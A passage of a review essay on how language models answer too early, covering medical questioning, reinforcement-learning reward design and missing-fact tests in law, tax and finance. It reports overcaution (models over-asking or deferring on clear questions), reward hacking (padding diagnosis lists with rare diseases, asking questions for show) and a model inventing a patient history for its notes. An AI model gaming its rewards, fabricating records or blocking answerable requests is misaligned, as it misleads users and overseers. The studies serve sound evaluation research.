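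Other evidence suggests caution. *MamaReason* (2026) cites two studies in which models' explanations left out factors that had influenced their predictions. Braitsch and colleagues found that all 32 models in OncoRounds scored worst on differentials, averaging 23 points lower than on diagnoses. So models often name the right disease without listing good alternatives, although differentials are also harder to score consistently.

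Working out what each explanation predicts seems to be harder than comparing predictions with results. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning outside medicine, seven models scored between 0.88 and 1.00 when given the predictions, but between 0.51 and 0.74 when they had to derive them. In one session, an AI agent settled on a wrong explanation before running any experiment that clearly separated it from the right one. When the agent later ran such an experiment, the result was 0.60, not the 0.79 its explanation predicted, but the agent could no longer change its answer.

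An evaluator can look for the same fault in a conversation log. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) treats every disease a model raises as creating obligations, such as checking the key evidence and ruling out alternatives. A chatbot that lists angina and then recommends an antacid without asking about exertion has not met one of these obligations.

An evaluator could test directly whether the list affects the response by stopping the model after it has written its differential, deleting angina, and letting it continue. If the model asks the same questions and gives the same advice with and without angina on the list, across many cases and repeated runs, the list isn't affecting the response.

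### The cost of long lists

Kämmer and colleagues quote a warning from the 2011 paper by Ely, Graber and Croskerry that differential checklists could lead to "excessive consultation or needless testing". The students in their study didn't order more tests, and the British GPs didn't gather more information. But the tests were simulated, so extra ones would have cost no money and frightened no patients.

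With real patients, each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a list of ten serious diseases leads to ten tests, each of which wrongly comes back positive in 5% of healthy people. If the errors are independent, a healthy person's chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Shimizu and colleagues' list for headache runs from migraine to brain tumour, and a chatbot user who reads it can't judge how unlikely most of the entries are.

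A model can avoid much of this by using the list without showing it. It could consider 30 causes of chest pain to choose a question, then show the user only the question about climbing stairs. If the user's answer makes a serious cause likely enough to change the advice, the model should name that cause and explain what to do about it.

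## Training models to gather information first

MedClarify calculates at every turn which question its model should ask. A developer can instead train the model to ask useful questions and to commit to an answer once it knows enough. The obvious way is to collect good consultations and train the model to imitate them.

### Where imitation falls short

In *ProMed*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with other kinds of training. They took multiple-choice exam cases, hid part of each patient's record, and had another language model play the patient and answer questions from the record. MedQA cases began with only the main complaint, while cases from CMB, a Chinese medical exam benchmark, began with half of the facts. The table shows the accuracy of one small model, Llama 3.1-8B.

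| Training | MedQA (%) | CMB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers at once | 48.3 | 44.1 |
| None, told to ask questions | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Imitates successful consultations | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| Imitates consultations with the most useful questions | 52.6 | 51.8 |
| The same, then rewards for the final answer | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| The same, then rewards for answer and questions | 55.6 | 59.3 |

Training a model to imitate a stronger model's successful consultations raised its accuracy on MedQA by only 1 point over answering immediately. Even successful consultations contain some useless questions, and the model learns to ask those too. Imitation also teaches it little about how to recover when it asks a poor question itself.

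Imitation is still a useful first step, because reinforcement learning can reward good questions only if the model sometimes asks them. When Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning without imitation first, accuracy on MedQA fell to 35.6%, below that of the untrained model.

### Practice, and the problem of credit

In reinforcement learning, the model learns by practising instead of copying. It starts with an incomplete case, questions a simulated patient and commits to a diagnosis. A program then scores the whole consultation. Medical students also practise on incomplete cases, often with an actor as the patient.

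*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated cases. In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and takes "a blood pressure pill", but she names the drug only if the model asks. It is lisinopril, which can cause dangerous swelling. The trained model asked, made the diagnosis and sent her to emergency care.

These systems mostly use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model goes through the same case several times, and each consultation gets an "advantage":

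advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model interviews the same patient with angina eight times and makes the right diagnosis four times. If a right diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the four successes have an advantage of about +1 and the four failures about −1. In one success, the model asked about spicy food, exertion and sleep. Training makes all three questions more likely, although only the one about exertion mattered.

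A successful outcome doesn't show which questions contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Over thousands of cases, a model can still learn which questions are useful because they appear more often in the successes, but it learns slowly and may find a shortcut first. Doctors face the same problem with the outcome feedback that Schiff recommends. A doctor who hears that a patient sent home with reflux had a heart attack knows that the diagnosis was wrong, but not which question would have prevented the mistake.

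### Rewarding the facts a question uncovers

Ding and colleagues reward each question for the facts it brings out. After every reply, the model writes down what it understands about the patient, and another model checks which facts from the full record appear there. The reward for a question is the total weight of the new facts.

The weights come from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The value of a set of facts S is the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer when it knows only those facts:

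v(S) = log P(correct answer | S)

A fact's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to v across every order in which the facts could be revealed. Suppose a patient has pain that starts when they climb stairs and eases with rest. Learning either fact raises v by 1, and then learning the other adds nothing. Removing either fact from the full record leaves v unchanged, so a method that removes facts one at a time would give both a value of 0. With Shapley values, whichever fact comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5.

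The reward for a whole consultation is

R = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + β × (sum of the questions' gains)

where α and β set the balance between the two parts. ProMed then divides the part for a right answer between the answer and the questions, in proportion to what each question uncovered. If the question about exertion gained three times as much as the one about sleep, it gets three times the credit.

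On MedQA, these additions improved on ordinary GRPO by only 1 point, which is less than the reported uncertainty in either score. The 8-point gain on CMB is much more convincing.

However, the formula rewards a question for uncovering any new fact, even an irrelevant one, because it converts Shapley values into weights that are always positive. In the example, a fact with a value of 0 would receive about 61% of the reward for either useful fact. This could teach a model to collect facts whether or not they are useful.

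### Rewarding questions that separate the diagnoses

In Mamede's study, Brazilian medical residents resisted bias after learning which findings distinguish similar diseases. Two of the rewards that researchers proposed in 2026 are meant to teach models the same thing.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, worked with pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, lists possible diagnoses and requests tests. After seeing the results, it gives a final diagnosis. If the correct diagnosis is in position i on a list of n, the list earns

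e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

Before the test results are in, τ is 0.8, and a list of three diagnoses earns a reward of 0.73 if the correct one comes first, 0.21 if it comes second and 0.06 if it comes third. Once the results are in, τ rises to 1.5, and the reward for putting the correct diagnosis first on a list of three falls to 0.56. A list with only the correct diagnosis earns 1 at either setting, so the model loses less reward for including other possibilities before the tests than after them.

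The model also earns a bonus of 0.1 if another model judges that its tests could tell the listed diseases apart. It soon learned to exploit the scoring by adding rare diseases to every list in case one was right, and by giving diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for diagnoses that contradict the case or that fit the known wrong alternatives as well as the right one.

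The trained 7-billion-parameter model included the right diagnosis in its first list in 64.8% of cases, slightly more than a model ten times its size without this training (62.4%). But after receiving the test results, it named the right diagnosis in only 38.2% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the larger model. The main comparison leaves out the small model without this training, so it doesn't show how much the training added. The training also gives the bonus for requesting a sensible test, whether or not the result improves the diagnosis.

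Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, judge a question by what its answer does for the diagnosis, and they include questions that the model thought of but didn't ask:

1. At a given point in the consultation, the model writes four possible next questions.
2. The simulated patient answers all four from the full record.
3. A separate scoring model reads the conversation with each answer added and estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis.
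4. Each question's credit is its probability minus the average of the four, divided by their standard deviation.
5. The consultation continues with only one of the questions.

Suppose the patient has angina. In this made-up example, the scoring model puts the probability of angina at 0.70 after the answer about exertion, 0.50 after the one about lying down, 0.45 after the one about food and 0.35 after the one about sleep. The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.147, so the credits are +1.4, 0, −0.3 and −1.0. Training makes the exertion question more likely even if the model actually asked about sleep.

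Li and colleagues added this credit to GRPO and compared the result with ordinary GRPO and with ATPO, which explores a branching tree of consultations and estimates how promising each branch is. The table shows averages over four sets of exam cases.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Questions per consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.5 | 1.46 |
| GRPO, final diagnosis only | 58.7 | 2.25 |
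| ATPO | 58.9 | 1.16 |
| PCQC | 63.1 | 1.51 |

PCQC was more accurate than GRPO, with a third fewer questions and about the same computing time. The improvement varied across the four sets and was almost zero on one. In a further test, which supports the idea behind PCQC, average accuracy on three of the sets was 59.6% with the full method, 54.2% when the researchers gave credit only to questions the model had asked, and 49.4% when they gave no credit for questions.

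The method looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. ProMed's Shapley values handle such combinations better.

### Too few questions and too many

None of these studies can say how many questions a model should have asked. Murphy and Saenz can, because they built artificial clinical tasks simple enough for a computer to calculate the best possible policy. They trained MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, and scored every version the same way:

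score = value of the final decision − 0.03 × number of questions

For some versions, they added a training reward for each question that reduced the model's uncertainty about the patient's condition:

training reward = score + λ × (total reduction in entropy)

In a task about chest and abdominal pain, the best policy asks 3.8 questions on average. The untrained model asked 2.5. After training on the final score alone, it asked only 1.8, yet its average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285. It had learned to ask fewer questions and choose a middling option that suits most patients. In one high-risk case, the best policy asks four questions and then starts emergency treatment, which scores 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which scores 0.17.

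With the extra reward, the average score rose to 0.313, but the model still asked only 2.1 questions. The clearest improvement was among moderate-risk patients. In 67% of these cases, at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best policy, compared with 38% after training on the final score alone. The evidence on emergencies is much weaker because the test set contained only two high-risk cases.

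Rewards for gathering information can also make a model ask too many questions. In a task about choosing a dose of blood thinner, the best policy is to ask roughly three.

| λ | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The balance between the reward and the penalty for asking explains most of the pattern. A useful question in this task reduces entropy by about 0.33, so its reward exceeds the penalty of 0.03 once λ is above 0.09. When λ is 0.2, the reward is 0.066, more than twice the penalty, whether or not the answer could change the dose. The earlier objection to information gain therefore applies here too. A better reward would depend on how much the answer improves the decision, which Murphy and Saenz suggest for future work.

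The number of questions also isn't a goal in itself. At λ = 0.1, the model asked almost as many questions as the best policy but scored slightly worse than with no extra reward. Asking could help only a little, because even a perfect policy would gain just 0.075 over giving every patient the same treatment.

Separate training for asking and deciding had a similar drawback. In the chest and abdominal pain task, that version was asking 5.0 questions by the end of training, and it kept questioning low-risk patients when it should have stopped.

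Reinforcement learning can even undo useful behavior that a model learned by imitation. In a prescription-renewal task, a model trained by imitation asked 2.8 questions on average and handled high-risk patients fairly well. Further training on the final score cut this to 1.3 questions. The average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. With the reward for reducing uncertainty, the high-risk score was still only 0.043.

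Reinforcement learning also depends on the examples a model first learns to imitate. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk case from those examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no correct emergency decisions to reward.

### New diseases and other subjects

The questioning skills that models learn in training transfer to some new material. Li and colleagues tested PCQC on 139 skin cases from a separate source, and it was right in 73.6% of them, compared with 67.9% for GRPO.

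ProMed's training transferred better from the Chinese exam to MedQA than the other way around. Training on the Chinese exam raised accuracy on MedQA to 57.5%, more than training on MedQA itself did. But training on MedQA barely helped on the Chinese exam, where accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 44.5% for the untrained model told to ask questions.

Outside medicine, ProMed made the model ask too often. In a test with general questions about a text, the trained model correctly sought clarification on 80% of the ambiguous questions, up from 60% before training, but took the right action on only 34% of the clear ones, down from 48%. The latter result was over-deferral, because these questions were clear and nothing was at stake, though Ding and colleagues call this caution desirable in high-stakes fields.

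Liévin and colleagues added a penalty starting at 30 turns to discourage excessive questioning, because without it their model went through symptoms exhaustively. In simulated cases designed to be difficult, the model missed a danger sign 45.5% of the time before training and 31.5% after. It underestimated the urgency about as often after training (4.5%) as before (4.0%).

Those cases came from the same source as the training cases, and the same system scored them. On two outside sets of simulated consultations, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one and from 53.5% to 60.0% on the other, but either gain could be due to chance. On a third benchmark, accuracy rose by 4.7 points when the model had to interview the patient and by 3.2 points when it received the whole case, so better questioning probably explains only part of the gain.

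On cancer cases, which were new to the model, an automated judge preferred the trained model's consultations 43% of the time and the untrained model's 19% of the time. Cancer specialists found the trained model's questions better targeted, but noted that it often asked several at once, which could overwhelm a frightened patient.

In a blinded comparison of 97 pairs of general consultations, physicians preferred the trained model in 88% of pairs. One pair shows that asking more questions isn't always better. The patient had symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The untrained model asked one question and told the patient to get emergency care, while the trained model first asked about risk factors and family history. Liévin and colleagues count the short consultation as a failure, partly because the untrained model then invented a medical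 history for its notes. Although the invented history was a serious fault, the model did nothing wrong by sending the patient for emergency care after one question.

### Real patients

The best evidence from a clinic concerns a system whose questioning was guided by instructions rather than learned through reinforcement learning. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 without medical fine-tuning. Following its instructions, it kept a list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and used both to choose questions. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the researchers analysed the 98 who then saw a clinician.

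AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Doctors who later read the conversations rarely found the history inadequate. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one, but spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms of a possible emergency that the patient turned out not to have.

These results provide little evidence about dangerous cases, because clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. The accuracy may also be somewhat overstated. Most of the clinicians who returned a survey had seen AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis.

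The researchers also looked at how AMIE's list changed during each conversation. When the final list was right, it had improved as the patient answered more questions. When it was wrong, further questions hadn't helped, but AMIE still became more certain. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably reflects premature closure. It might also mean the patient needed an examination or a blood test, which no question in a chat could replace.

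There is much less evidence from real patients for models that learned to ask questions through reinforcement learning. Liévin and colleagues cite one such system, DoctorAgent-RL, which its developers tried with real patients, but Liévin's team has not yet tested its own system that way.

### Easy patients and questions for show

Simulated patients probably give better information than real ones. Most of them answer from a complete and accurate record, whereas a real person may not know which pill they take, or may forget that the pain started on the stairs. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when a different language model played the patient, but they didn't test real patients. In Bean and colleagues' trial, results with simulated patients were a poor predictor of results with real ones.

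Liévin and colleagues made their simulated patients harder to interview. Some play down symptoms, and all answer only the first question when a message contains several. Physicians judged nearly all the conversations realistic. Even so, a patient who names a drug whenever the model asks is easier to help than one who doesn't know the name. *BALAR* (2026) describes a reward that partly accounts for this. The reward is zero for questions the patient can't answer, and repeated questions receive a small penalty.

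A model may also learn to ask questions that look thorough but don't affect its advice, because it can earn some rewards without using what it finds out. ProMed gives some credit for any new fact, Hua and colleagues give a bonus for tests that seem sensible, and ResidencyRL gives part of its reward for covering topics such as work and lifestyle.

An evaluator can test whether a model uses the answers to its questions by changing the user's answer and keeping the rest of the case the same. The test for a differential is similar, but it changes the list of possible diagnoses. For example, a model might ask a user with burning chest pain whether climbing stairs brings it on. If its advice is the same for either answer across many otherwise identical cases, the model is asking the question without using the answer.

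Rewarding a model only for how useful the user's answer is doesn't settle whether the model should have asked. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which isn't about medicine, uses separate rewards for the two. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, and the other depends on whether the original request was ambiguous. To use the second in medicine, developers would need clinicians to label which messages call for a question, and the labeled set would have to include plenty that don't.

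## Legal, financial and other questions outside medicine

Models also answer too early when a tenant, a taxpayer or someone who has just lost their job leaves out the fact that decides their case. But a missing fact often has a different effect in law or finance than in diagnosis, so some of the medical remedies are poorly suited to these questions.

### Instructions given in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six nonmedical tasks, including writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and nobody told the model that more was coming. In one problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay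 makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

The models scored 39% lower on average when they got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original scores, so rewording the instruction as pieces explains little of the loss. Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones, and two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction also more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

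Laban and colleagues blame early guesses for much of this. The models filled in missing details, proposed a full solution, and kept building on it after later messages contradicted it. The best evidence that they don't recover is a variant in which the user repeated every piece of information in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list in a new conversation. It had all the facts both times, so its earlier answers probably account for the difference.

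Another of their figures is weaker evidence. On the code and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. But each conversation ended as soon as an answer was right. If the researchers measured position against the conversation's actual length, a correct first answer always counted as late because it ended the conversation. That would produce a gap even if early answers did no harm.

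Models can sometimes recover from a wrong first answer, as GPT-5-mini did in most such cases in MINT. Switching from one multiple-choice option to another is probably easier than abandoning a page of code.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, a user's dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the user asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark defines abstaining broadly, to include asking for the weight or explaining that the dose depends on it.

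None of the 20 models abstained reliably, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model, using the copies its developers published from each stage of training. Training on sample conversations made it better at abstaining on most kinds of question but worse when the context was incomplete. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the sample conversations contained few questions with incomplete context. This somewhat supports the view that models learn to answer early because their training questions are usually complete.

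Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally didn't increase abstention, and sometimes reduced it. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave definite final answers, sometimes based on invented facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models contain internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain accordingly.

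The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested later models in *Solving versus Verifying*. They removed a necessary number, such as a person's income, from US tax cases and told six models to give no figure if the facts didn't determine one. The four models that reasoned step by step abstained in 27%, 65%, 68% and 92% of cases, and the two that answered directly abstained in 60% and 85%. Reasoning models varied widely, and the test doesn't show that reasoning itself makes models abstain less. The comparison between reasoning and direct models is rough, though, because the two direct models got most of the cases with nothing removed wrong.

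### Benefits, lawsuits and investments

The clearest results on missing facts come from unemployment insurance. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department and used its training materials for claims officers to write 250 questions. They left one to four facts that an officer would need out of 139 questions, so the right response to those was that nobody could decide the case yet. All the systems tested received the relevant law and the department's guidance.

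With a basic prompt, four AI systems recognised an average of only 15% of these cases as undecidable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied the claim in 94 of the 139 cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The systems were partly following instructions, because the prompt called for a "clear determination". More detailed instructions required them to defer when critical facts were missing.

| System | Correct when facts were complete | Correct when facts were missing |
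|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, basic prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checklist system | 89% | 89% |

The detailed instructions made GPT-5.2 too cautious. Afane and colleagues' checklist system, in the last row, avoided this. It lists every fact that the law and the guide require, marks each one as stated or not, and then reviews those marks. It decides the case only if no essential fact is missing. Merging the review into the marking step reduced accuracy on cases with missing facts to 70%.

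This is a content checklist, and it works well partly because the state had already written down what an officer needs to know. The test also suits the checklist because the researchers made cases incomplete by cleanly removing facts, whereas real claims contain vague statements and conflicting accounts.

Lawsuits are harder. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 432 Chinese civil judgments into pairs of simulated consultations, one with the decisive facts and one without them. Models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the court, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 from the incomplete consultation, 0.52 after asking up to three questions, and 0.65 from the complete one. Asking questions recovered about 40% of the score lost to the missing facts, compared with about a quarter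 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zhang and colleagues constructed conversations in which the model's questions missed the facts that decided the answer. All three models tested this way scored lower than when they asked no questions, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 0.39.

In finance, a premature answer can be true but answer a different question from the one the user meant. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studies Indian mutual funds, which come in a Direct plan and a Regular plan with different fees. One fund returned 14.72% a year under the Direct plan and 13.97% under the Regular plan. A user who asks for "the return" could get either figure, and both would pass a check against the data.

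In another test, an agent had to calculate how much an investor would receive from selling a fund. The investor lived outside India, so the fund would withhold tax. When the researchers deleted residency from the investor's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for an Indian resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that residency was missing. When the profile was complete, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better, looking up the facts they needed without prompting and answering both of the study's test cases correctly in every run. The study shows how the error happens but can't establish its frequency, because it used only two cases and included Gemini 3.1 Pro on the basis of its failures in earlier trials.

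A model can get the missing fact and still answer wrongly. In one set of 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's status every time but repeated a calculator's figure for a resident in 14. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous questions about company reports, found that models often asked the right question but reached the right answer in at most 28.9% of cases. They got 93 to 95% right when given the intended meaning directly.

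### A tenant with an eviction notice

Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord has given me seven days to pay the rent I owe or get out. Is the notice valid?" Texas normally requires three days' notice for unpaid rent and New York requires 14, so the same notice can be long enough in one state and too short in the other.

When an answer depends on place, a model that replies without asking has to assume one, perhaps without saying so. Huang (2025) gives the example, in *Who won the last elections?*, of a Llama model that was asked "When did we become a unified country?" and assumed that "we" meant the United States. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes a similar error in which a reply to a housing question gives a general 30-day deadline for a claim, although the deadline depends on the place, the lease, the date of the notice and the forum.

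Several facts could reverse the answer about the eviction notice:

- **Where the home is.** This determines the notice period and what the notice has to say.
- **When and how the notice arrived.** A notice can fail because the landlord miscounted the days or delivered it in a way the law doesn't accept.
- **What the lease says.** It may promise the tenant more time.
- **Whether the landlord has accepted rent since.** Under an Alabama statute reproduced in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), a landlord who knowingly accepts rent after a default generally loses the right to end the tenancy over that default.
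- **Whether the tenant had recently complained about the home.** The same statute gives tenants a defence against a retaliatory eviction.

The model should ask about the place first, because the answer determines which other facts matter. It should then ask about the rest in plain words, since tenants may not know that accepting rent has legal consequences. In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, eight students without legal training read about real cases and then described them from memory. They included 68% of the key facts, compared with 87% for eight law students.

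The model can still give some useful advice before the tenant replies, because that advice holds whether or not the notice is valid. In most of the United States, a notice isn't a court order, and a landlord has to go to court to remove a tenant. The tenant shouldn't move out just because of the notice, should never ignore court papers, and should contact a legal aid office before the seven days run out. This advice is the legal equivalent of safety-netting in medicine.

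### Where the comparison with diagnosis breaks down

A patient's answer about exertion is evidence about a hidden cause, whereas a tenant's address determines which legal rule applies, and the tenant almost certainly knows their address. A ranked list of possible explanations therefore adds little to an answer about the tenant's question, and a list of legal requirements is much more useful.

Disputes about what happened are closer to diagnosis, because a lawyer has to consider competing accounts and ask what evidence would distinguish them. For example, a landlord may say the rent never arrived while the tenant says it did. *DLawBench* (2026) uses 461 Chinese and US court cases to compare what a client believes with what the court found, and it marks 3,800 of its 5,532 pairs of facts as disputed.

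Base rates are also harder to find in law. Doctors can estimate how often burning chest pain comes from the heart, but the share of eviction notices that are invalid will vary from place to place, and court records leave out tenants who moved without going to court. Base rates matter less when one question settles the point, as asking for the address settles which state's law applies. Asking about exertion, by contrast, still left a small chance of heart disease.

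The largest difference from medicine is that mistakes are harder to discover afterwards. A patient sent home with a diagnosis of reflux may come back with a heart attack, which can alert the doctor to the mistake. A tenant who obeys an invalid notice may never learn that it was invalid, so the chatbot's mistake may go undetected. Court verdicts and investment returns are also poor tests of advice, because a verdict depends partly on the evidence and the lawyers, and a reckless investment can make money. Whether someone should sell a fund also depends partly on what they want the money for, so two people with identical finances could rightly make different decisions.

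Premature closure is in one respect easier to test in tax than in medicine. Tax rules usually give an answer that a program can calculate, so researchers can tell exactly when a missing number makes a case unanswerable. In MedEVM, by contrast, three language models had to judge when the evidence was sufficient.

These differences matter most for remedies that rely on rival explanations or known outcomes. MedClarify chooses questions using a list of candidate explanations with probabilities, so its method could suit a dispute over whether the rent arrived but not the question of which state's law applies. Rewarding a model for its final answer works if the answer can be calculated, but verdicts are a noisy substitute, and personal aims have no correct answer to check against. Developers could instead reward a model for identifying the missing facts. A test in *Thomson* (2026) takes this approach.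 In one of its cases, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the missing facts include which state's law applies and who owns the goat.

Asking for a deciding fact requires only a rule that identifies the fact, not probabilities or a later outcome. Withholding an answer doesn't require them either, but it does require a standard for how much information is enough. Sadowski and Chudziak show why in a test where they also added contradictory facts to tax cases, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models abstained on at most 15% of these cases when asked to calculate the tax, but detected 75 to 83% of the contradictions when asked only to check the facts. A harness that withheld the answer whenever the check found a contradiction reduced accuracy on intact cases by at most about 5 percentage points.

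The same check would have been useless for deciding when to withhold an answer over missing facts, because it reported something missing in 80% of the intact cases. It often cited details the case didn't need, such as itemised deductions. Yadav and colleagues had a similar problem with a prompt that made a small model compare its data with the question before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but the model asked the user a question in 33 cases, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none.

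The checklist for unemployment claims avoided most of this over-deferral because the state's guide showed which facts were essential. Developers could compile a similar checklist for eviction notices from each state's housing law. No statute lists the facts someone needs to decide whether to sell a fund, and the model would have to start by asking what the money is for.
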